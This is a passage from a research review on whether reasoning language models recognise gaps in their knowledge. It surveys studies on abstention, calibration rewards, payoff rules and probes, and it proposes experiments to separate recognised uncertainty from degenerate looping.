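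Yeom and colleagues measured how often nine instruction-tuned models gave a wrong response while assigning the correct answer a probability of at least 0.2. As a share of all wrong responses, these cases rose with model size, from 16% in the smallest models to 41% in a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 47% in a Llama model with 70 billion. The researchers conclude that larger models increasingly give wrong answers despite having the right one available.

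That conclusion is too strong for most of the cases. In about 80% of them, the model's first token fitted the correct answer and the error came later, for example when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" might have reflected confidence in Levine. The cases in which the first token didn't fit the correct answer are better evidence. They make up between 2.9% and 10.2% of all wrong responses.

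Even that smaller group matters for the argument about gaps, because a model can hold two competing answers without any hesitation in its output. Decoding picks one and the model carries on. Larger instruction-tuned models also put more probability on the wrong token in these cases. In the Qwen models, that probability rose with size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the instruction-tuned versions but stayed at about 0.30 in the others. Each time a reasoning model rechecks its answer, it could choose a different one. It might therefore alternate between two answers, one of them correct, without having recognised that it lacks anything. The experiments don't test this, since they used short answers and models without reasoning traces.

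### Whether expressed doubt reports a state

Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on its internal state. They asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a particular player, film, city or song. It leaned towards "yes" even for names it had got every fact wrong about, so its stated confidence was a poor guide to its knowledge.

The researchers then altered the same features that had controlled refusals. Amplifying the unknown-name feature made "yes" less likely for known names, and amplifying the known-name feature made "yes" more likely for unknown names. The model's report therefore depends on the state to some extent. But Ferrando and colleagues describe the effect as slight, and the report leans towards the wrong answer by default, so it falls short of the accurate self-report that the third grade of gap detection requires.

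They also found a feature in another small Gemma model that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, the feature responds to passages about things that nobody has disclosed or found out, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. It also makes words associated with the unknown more likely. This is a plausible link between internal uncertainty and doubtful wording, but the feature seems to represent information that is unknown in general, which a model could express without assessing its own knowledge.

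Doubt in a reasoning trace is an equally unreliable guide to whether a model will abstain. Pramono and colleagues sampled responses in which models should have abstained but didn't, and checked whether the traces contained doubt that the final answers left out. Qwen3-VL Think left out such doubt most often, in 24% of cases. Yet with an ordinary prompt, it abstained less often than the version without reasoning. When a question about a complete video rested on a false premise, for example, it abstained 71.7% of the time, compared with 82.3% for the other version.

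Reasoning instead raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's abstention by 4 to 13 percentage points. The difference between the two families suggests that how a model was trained to reason affects whether an internal signal of not knowing leads it to abstain. Pramono and colleagues suspect that some training rewards fluent, committed reasoning without penalising speculation. They don't test this explanation, but Arora and colleagues' experiments with rewards for abstention support it.

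### Naming what is missing

A model that has really found a gap should be able to identify what is missing. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) tested a similar ability in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*. Programs in Prolog, a programming language, consist of facts and rules, and a statement is provable if it follows from them. For example, a rule might allow people to enter if they have a pass and are on the list. Without the fact that Ana has a pass, the program can't prove that she can enter.

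The researchers generated 2,400 problems, half of them provable. They made the unprovable ones by altering a single necessary fact, so each has one definite gap. The proofs are up to 22 steps deep, and the longest programs have a median length of about 62,000 tokens. Only one rule leads to each conclusion, so the model has to keep track of a single chain but never has to choose between routes.

All eight reasoning models did well on short proofs, but most were close to guessing beyond ten steps. Even GPT-5.5, the best of them, got only 67% right at twenty steps. As the proofs got longer, many of the models answered more often that the statement couldn't be proved, whether or not it could. This looks like caution, and it produces correct answers on the half of the problems that are unprovable.

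At the greatest depth, GPT-5.5 correctly judged 84 statements to be unprovable, but its explanation named the altered fact in only 34 of these cases. In 21, it pointed to facts that were provable, in 15 the explanation was vague or incomplete, and in 14 it gave none. OpenAI provides only summaries of the model's reasoning, and GPT-5.5 itself classified the explanations, with researchers checking a tenth of the problems by hand. The model may therefore have identified the altered fact in some of the cases where the explanation was vague or missing. The 21 false explanations are harder to account for in this way. When GPT-5.5 wrongly called a provable statement unprovable, it typically began the chain correctly, then made a mistake and claimed that a fact was missing when it was there.

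DeepSeek-V4-Pro did much worse. It called 91 of the 100 unprovable statements unprovable, but it also said this of 97 of the 100 provable ones. It mentioned the altered fact in only 11% of its correct verdicts. At this depth, its verdicts did not indicate whether anything was missing, even though each answer taken alone reads as if the model had found a gap.

The Qwen3.5 models usually failed by running out of tokens before reaching a verdict, even on ten-step proofs where the program was only about 2,500 tokens long. Their traces grew longer as the proofs got deeper. Al-Negheimish and colleagues allowed them about 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 they gave most of the other models. They acknowledge that a larger limit might improve accuracy, so some of these runs may still have been making progress. But other models gave a quick "no" on the same problems, usually without being able to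 identify what was missing.

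## Experiments that would separate recognised uncertainty from degenerate generation

Recognised uncertainty and degenerate generation would lead to much the same failures on hard questions, so observing more failures won't establish whether a model recognised that it didn't know. Researchers can test between the two explanations by changing one thing about a run and keeping the rest fixed, because their predictions then differ.

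The table lists six such changes. Learning errors and unrecognised uncertainty are both explanations for degenerate generation, in which the model keeps producing text without internally representing a gap in its knowledge.

| Change | Recognised gap | Learning errors and decoding | Unrecognised uncertainty | Token limits and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the token limit | Few new right answers; the model wavers for longer or abstains | Longer repetition | Longer repetition, or an invented answer | Missing answers become answers, many of them right |
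| Raise the temperature or penalise repetition | Still no answer, or an abstention | Fewer loops, and some problems solved | Fewer loops, but more invented answers | Little change |
| Demand an answer and a confidence just before the loop | "I don't know", or unusually low confidence | Often a usable answer, with ordinary confidence | A wrong answer, with uninformative confidence | Better answers the later the interruption comes |
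| Let another model continue from that point | It finishes only if it has the missing knowledge | A better-trained model finishes even if it knows no more | A stronger model that also lacks the fact invents one | Either model finishes, given enough tokens |
| Offer "I don't know" under stated payoffs | Loops become abstentions as wrong answers cost more | No response | No response | No response |
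| Steer a signal of not knowing | Weakening it turns loops into answers; strengthening it causes loops on known questions | No more effect than an unrelated change of the same size | An effect only if the change also flattens the next-token probabilities | No effect, unless the trace changes length |

These predictions are inferences, and someone who holds one of the views might dispute a few of them. Runs may also fail to settle for different reasons. A model could loop on long division because of a learning error and waver over the Ardmoor bridge because it has recognised that it does not know the answer, so researchers should sort the runs by type of question before averaging.

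### More tokens and different decoding

Raising the token limit shows which unfinished runs were still making progress. It is cleanest to resume an unfinished run from its saved text, so that only the limit changes. Restarting would spoil the comparison, because some problems get an answer on a second attempt even under the old limit, as at least eleven did for Oladri and colleagues.

Researchers have already run the test in this row, with mixed results. Given more tokens, models solved many mathematics problems, but half of the models that Dai and Fan retested on counting ran out of tokens again. When a run still doesn't end, the test can't distinguish between the other three views.

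Experiments that raise the temperature should record what replaces the loop, as well as how often the model loops. A right answer suggests that the model could solve the problem all along, an invented answer fits the fallback view, and an explicit abstention would favour recognition. When Pipis and colleagues raised the temperature, most loops disappeared from the OpenThinker3 models, but their responses stayed much longer than those of their teacher, QwQ-32B. A model that has stopped looping can therefore still use up its tokens.

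A very high temperature would cause errors of its own and spoil this test, and a repetition penalty suppresses loops regardless of their cause. Researchers have run this test thoroughly on mathematics. For missing facts, the main evidence comes from the older models that Ivgi and colleagues studied, which made up more facts at higher temperatures. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with reasoning models and facts they demonstrably lack.

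### Stepping in just before the loop

Once a model is looping, the probability of another repetition approaches 1, so researchers have to ask about its confidence before the loop starts. They can find where the repetition begins in a saved run, go back a few hundred tokens, and ask the model for an answer and the probability that it is right. They should do the same with runs that ended in wrong answers, interrupting them at the same length and on equally hard questions, because confidence may be low halfway through any long problem. If the model had recognised that it did not know, it should be less confident before a loop than before an ordinary wrong answer.

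In earlier tests, forced answers were often right, but the model wasn't asked for its probability of being right just before a loop. Asking is useful only if the model's stated confidence carries information, and after ordinary reasoning training it may carry none. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. When they rewarded only right answers, the model's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50).

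They then added a reward for accurate confidence. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated probability of being right, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)²

For an answer with a true chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, the answer's chance of being right, reaching p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance. With p = 0.3, for example, stating 90% confidence gives an average score of −0.27, while stating 30% gives 0.09.

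Accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed, but calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less, with an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA. Calibration can improve more than this ability because a model that always states its average accuracy is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which of its answers are right.

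Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) used a different target in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*. They sampled several answers to each question, measured how much the meanings varied, and converted the result into a probability of error. They then rewarded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for stating a probability close to that value. On factual questions, calibration error fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, compared with 15.7% for a squared-error reward like the one above. On GSM8K, which was not part of the training, calibration error was 3.2% with their reward and 33.3% with the squared-error reward, yet both methods separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.67. For the test before a loop, comparing how a model ranks its runs would therefore be safer than taking its percentages literally.

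In both studies, the model stated its confidence after completing an answer. Whether the training carries over to an interrupted run is unknown, so this row is only partly tested. The interruption could also distort the result if the model takes it as a sign that something has gone wrong. This is another reason to interrupt ordinary runs in the same way.

Having another model continue a looping trace tests whether the text so far leaves a way forward. QwQ-32B escaped from a loop that had trapped its student, and Pipis and colleagues report that its sampled continuations were also far more likely to contain the ideas needed for progress. But QwQ-32B is much larger and probably has more factual knowledge, so its escape fits both the learning-error view and the recognition view. A better substitute would have the same factual knowledge as the student and differ only in how well it had learned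 to reason. The substitute might also ignore the earlier work and start afresh, which researchers could check by giving it the question alone and seeing whether it solves the problem just as often. The published evidence consists of a few traces, so this prediction remains almost untested.

### The payoff rule

Suppose the prompt offers 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −k for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

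p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−k) = p − k(1 − p)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, so when p(1 + k) > k, or

p > k/(1 + k)

With k = 0, guessing is always worthwhile. With k = 1, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% with k = 3 and 90% with k = 9.

Other scoring scales lead to the same rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − τ points for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, so τ is itself the threshold. At τ = 0.85, a right answer earns 0.15 points and a wrong one loses 0.85, which is equivalent to k ≈ 5.7. The paper notes that such a rule creates an incentive but doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of success.

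If loops come from recognised uncertainty, they should turn into abstentions as k rises, starting with the questions the model is least likely to answer correctly. The model would already have registered that it lacks the answer, and the prompt now makes it worthwhile to say so. Degenerate loops should occur at the same rate whatever k is, because nothing that sustains them depends on the scoring.

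The prompt also has to set a score for giving no answer at all. If that score is 0, a model that loops does as well as one that abstains, so the scoring doesn't favour abstaining over looping. A missing answer should therefore score −k or lower.

Studies differ on how to score unfinished runs, and the choice can largely determine the result. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* counts truncated outputs as errors, while Moon counts a reasoning model's unfinished runs as abstentions. Under Moon's scoring, the reasoning model OLMo 3 Think averaged −0.43 at k = 3 and −1.98 at k = 9. Counting the unfinished runs as wrong would have lowered these scores to −0.94 and −3.96.

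### How models respond to stated payoffs

Moon's study, the nearest existing test, gave short factual questions to twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt stated a threshold t, which corresponds to k/(1 + k). At t = 0.75, adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points.

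Offering a way to abstain and raising the penalty for errors are therefore separate changes. If a test introduced them together, researchers would mistake the effect of the wording for an effect of the penalty. The option to abstain has to be present at every value of k, including zero.

Moon also gave OLMo 3 Think 100 questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The last column below is the number of runs Moon counted as abstentions minus the number of unfinished runs.

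| Stated threshold | Unfinished runs | Finished replies graded as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 3% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 16% |

Stating the rule produced more abstentions, but the number of unfinished runs hardly changed. The new abstentions seem to have come mainly from runs that would otherwise have given an answer, as one would expect if the unfinished runs were degenerate. This is weak evidence, because with 100 questions a difference of five runs could easily be chance, and some unfinished runs may have been making progress. The finished replies didn't change with the higher threshold either, so the model may not have used the number at all.

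Many models seem to ignore the penalty for a wrong answer when deciding whether to answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied this penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 99%, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to base the decision on their own confidence made almost no difference.

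The researchers then applied the payoff rule from outside, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode from −0.610 to −0.033, on a scale where always abstaining scores 0. The stated confidence therefore contained information that the model hadn't used when deciding whether to answer.

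The most serious threat to the payoff test is that loops unresponsive to k could be degenerate, or the model could have recognised its uncertainty and ignored the stakes. The test therefore needs a model that, on questions where it finishes, abstains more as k rises. Such models may exist, since Moon mentions a study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, they still did worse than if they had always abstained.

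Researchers could also train the response into a model. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) used the same payoffs as training rewards, and different penalties produced models that took different amounts of risk. Comparing loop rates across these models would avoid relying on the prompt. But training that penalises missing answers will discourage loops whatever causes them, so the training reward should leave out unfinished runs, even though the test penalises them.

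A payoff test should also use several phrasings and count a result only if it holds across them, because wording can change how often a model answers. Moon trained copies of OLMo 3 7B to abstain below a threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, which hadn't appeared in training, they answered about 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to 93% or more. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) offers a suitable template, which states the points for right, wrong and refused answers and asks for reasoning before the final choice. It would need one more line giving the penalty for a missing answer. Apart from Moon's small comparison, no published test seems to have varied the payoffs and counted loops.

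### Better accuracy by accident

Loops can look like good judgement even when they have nothing to do with it. In an invented example, a model attempts 600 easy questions and 400 hard ones. If it always answered, it would get 90% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones right. Hard questions need longer traces, which give a mechanical fault more chances to start a loop, so 5% of the easy runs and 60% of the hard runs loop. Within each group, loops occur at random.

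| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Right if the model always answered | 540 (90%) | 100 (25%) | 640 (64%) |
| Loops | 30 | 240 | 270 |
| Questions answered | 570 | 160 | 730 |
| Right among those answered | 513 (90%) | 40 (25%) | 553 (76%) |

Accuracy among answered questions rises from 64% to 76% overall but stays the same within each group. Because 183 of the 270 loops fall on questions that the model would have got wrong, someone who saw only the totals might conclude that it knew when to hold back.

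More generally, let ℓ be the loop rate for each level of difficulty and a the accuracy the model would have if it always answered. If loops are random within each level, then

accuracy among answered = average a − Cov(ℓ, a) / (1 − average ℓ)

The covariance Cov(ℓ, a) is negative when levels with more loops have lower accuracy, so subtracting it raises the result. Here it is −0.0858, and dividing by 0.73 gives the increase of about 12 points.

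If the model had instead recognised which hard questions it would get wrong, and all 240 of its loops on hard questions had been on those, it would have got 100 of the remaining 160 right, raising its accuracy on the hard questions it answered from 25% to 62.5%. Improved accuracy among equally hard questions is therefore much better evidence of recognition than improved overall accuracy, although questions in the same group will never be exactly equal in difficulty.

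Something like accidental selection happened in a real evaluation. Moon tested a version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, from partway through its training. At a threshold of 0.75, 99% of its replies hit a limit of 256 tokens, and the grader treated many of them as abstentions. The replies that counted as answers were 90% accurate, compared with 46% for the next version. The partly trained version also scored better than always abstaining, which none of the twelve main versions did. Its abstention rate barely changed with the threshold, from 72% at 0.5 to 73% at 0.9, so it wasn't using the threshold to decide when to answer. Moon attributes the good score to the grader's treatment of truncated replies.

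Unstable answers can also be useful even if the model has not recognised that it does not know. *Second Guess* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters by asking every multiple-choice question twice, adding "I don't know" as a fifth option the second time. Any change in a model's choice counted as an abstention. On average across four benchmarks, this cut the share of wrong answers from 40.3% to 20.1%. Composite risk, which also counts abstentions on questions the model had first got right, fell from 40.3% to 29.4%.

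The models rarely chose "I don't know". Of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers on one benchmark, only two changed to that option, while 21 changed to other answers. A procedure outside the model turned this instability into abstention, much as a token limit might when a reasoning model keeps changing its answer. Inserting an option may also change the other options' letters, so some of the switching might have happened after any change to the list. The models answered without writing out their reasoning, so the study can't show whether the same instability causes loops.

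### A missing fact or a hard problem

To find out whether missing knowledge causes loops, researchers have to vary what a reasoning model knows without making the question harder. They could do this by fine-tuning the model on documents about 400 invented bridges. The documents would give the river and engineer of every bridge, but the opening year of only half. For the other half, they would replace the year with another detail, such as the colour of the railings. Every bridge should appear equally often, because Ferrando and colleagues found that models respond differently to familiar and unfamiliar names.

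Using two copies of the model would make the comparison much stronger. One copy learns the opening years of the odd-numbered bridges, and the other learns those of the even-numbered bridges. Both copies then get identically worded questions, each about a fact that only one of them has learned. The length or general difficulty of a question therefore cannot explain a difference between the copies.

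The experiment varies the number of reasoning steps separately from whether the model has learned the relevant fact. An easy question requires only the year the Ardmoor bridge opened, while a hard one requires a long calculation that starts from that year. The steps in the calculation are the same whether or not the model has learned the year.

| | One step | Many steps |
|---|---|---|
| Year taught | Neither difficulty | Hard problem only |
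| Year withheld | Missing fact only | Both |

For each question, researchers would measure the effect of the missing fact by subtracting the loop rate of the copy that learned the year from that of the copy that lacks it. The strong claim requires a clear positive effect even on one-step questions, and few wrong answers from the copy that lacks the year. If long procedures cause the loops, the loop rate should rise in both copies as the number of steps increases, and differ little between them. Researchers would also have to record abstentions, wrong answers, and runs that were still making progress when they hit the limit.

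A positive effect would show that missing facts cause loops, but not that the model has recognised that it does not know the answer, because the fallback view also predicts those loops. Repeating the questions with different payoffs would help distinguish the two explanations.

Fine-tuning could spoil this experiment in several ways. A model may recall a year when asked directly but fail to use it in a longer calculation, so researchers need to test both. Training on documents that confidently state hundreds of facts may also lead the model to treat every question about a bridge as answerable, making it more likely to invent an answer. Or the training may damage the model's ability to end a run, which researchers could detect by asking questions on unrelated topics. As a final check, they could put the missing year in the prompt, which should stop the loop if the year's absence caused it.

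Nobody seems to have run this design on a reasoning model and counted loops. In a related experiment, Damani and colleagues removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs from HotpotQA questions while keeping the total at eight paragraphs. This controls for how much the model has to read, but the information is missing from the prompt rather than from the model's memory.

### The model's own signal against an outsider's

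A model has privileged access to its uncertainty if its internal state predicts its own failures better than an outsider could. For non-commitment, the outsider should get every advantage. It should know the length, subject and number of steps of each question, and how often other models fail on it. It should also include another capable model that reads the question. Researchers would then measure

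gain = AUROC(outside information + the model's own signal) − AUROC(outside information)

on questions that neither predictor has seen. The main comparison should use only failed runs and try to separate loops from wrong answers. The two copies from the invented world suit this test well. If the second copy's activations predict the first copy's loops as well as the first copy's own activations do, the signal is about the question.

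Moon ran a similar control for abstention. Moon trained one version of OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to estimates of its own chance of being right, and another with the same number of abstentions, chosen using a different model's estimates. The first version scored 0.0008 points per question less than the second, and it also failed to beat a policy based on other models' accuracy. Moon concluded that the model had learned which questions are difficult, and declined to call this self-knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own estimates did help, by 0.020 points, but that result comes from one training run and 500 questions. Any privileged access seems to be small and to depend on the model.

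The evidence from confidence training is also unclear. On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' model had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.66 for a separate classifier. On other benchmarks, the figures were 0.68 and 0.58 respectively. But the classifier was hardly independent of the model, because it started from the same base model, and it rated answers from another version of the model.

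The outsider should also see the trace up to the moment of prediction, because its wording can reveal a lot. Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, tested whether detectors of wrong answers use the reasoning. They replaced every final answer with the correct one without changing the reasoning, and in a separate check they deleted the steps that announced the answer. A detector that depends on the reasoning should give similar results in both checks. One detector, applied to Gemma-3-27B's answers to difficult science questions, had an AUROC of 0.24 in the first and 0.59 in the second.

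Zollicoffer and colleagues also built a scorer that uses only text features such as hedging, question marks, step length and differences in vocabulary between traces. It often matched or beat more complex detectors, and its AUROC reached 0.84 in one setting but fell below 0.5 in another. A probe that predicts loops from activations therefore has to beat these simple features, because otherwise it may be detecting that the text has started to ramble. They call their checks necessary but not sufficient, and the checks control only for the final answer. For loops, researchers should also remove repeated passages and hedging phrases from the trace and recompute the activations before testing the probe.

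The fallback view suggests another predictor to compare against, one that uses only the next-token probabilities. In *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) added the entropy at each token to a measure of how much the probabilities had changed since the previous token. The highest value of this sum in a run predicted wrong answers on GSM8K with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74. They don't regard it as a measure of confidence. If a supposed signal of not knowing predicts loops no better than this sum does, flattened or unstable probabilities are enough to explain the result.

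Chen and colleagues also found that instability late in a run led to failure more often than early instability. Their main tests stopped at 128 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long loops, and some of the late failures may have occurred only because the run reached that limit.

A weak outside predictor would make the model's own signal look privileged even if it were not. Choosing the best of many layers on the same questions used for the final score would have the same effect.

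### Changing the signal before repetition begins

Steering can make a model decline a question it could answer, but no published experiment seems to have steered a signal of not knowing and counted how often the model loops. The invented world is a good place to look for that signal. Researchers could compare activations within one copy of the model on taught and withheld years, and check that the same difference appears for other kinds of missing fact. Then, before any repetition starts, they would strengthen the signal on questions about years the model has learned and weaken it on questions about years it hasn't.

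Researchers need to compare strengthening the signal with making an unrelated change of the same size, but this control doesn't rule out the fallback view. Strengthening the signal might flatten the next-token probabilities, which might be enough to cause the loop. Researchers could measure the flattening and reproduce it in other runs by briefly raising the temperature at the same point. If loops increase equally in both cases, the experiment has shown only that flat probabilities cause them.

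Steering could also fail here, as it has elsewhere, because it damages the text in general or because other components still carry the same information. The evidence would be most convincing if the loop rate rose and fell with the signal and the model also reported, when asked, that it didn't know the year.
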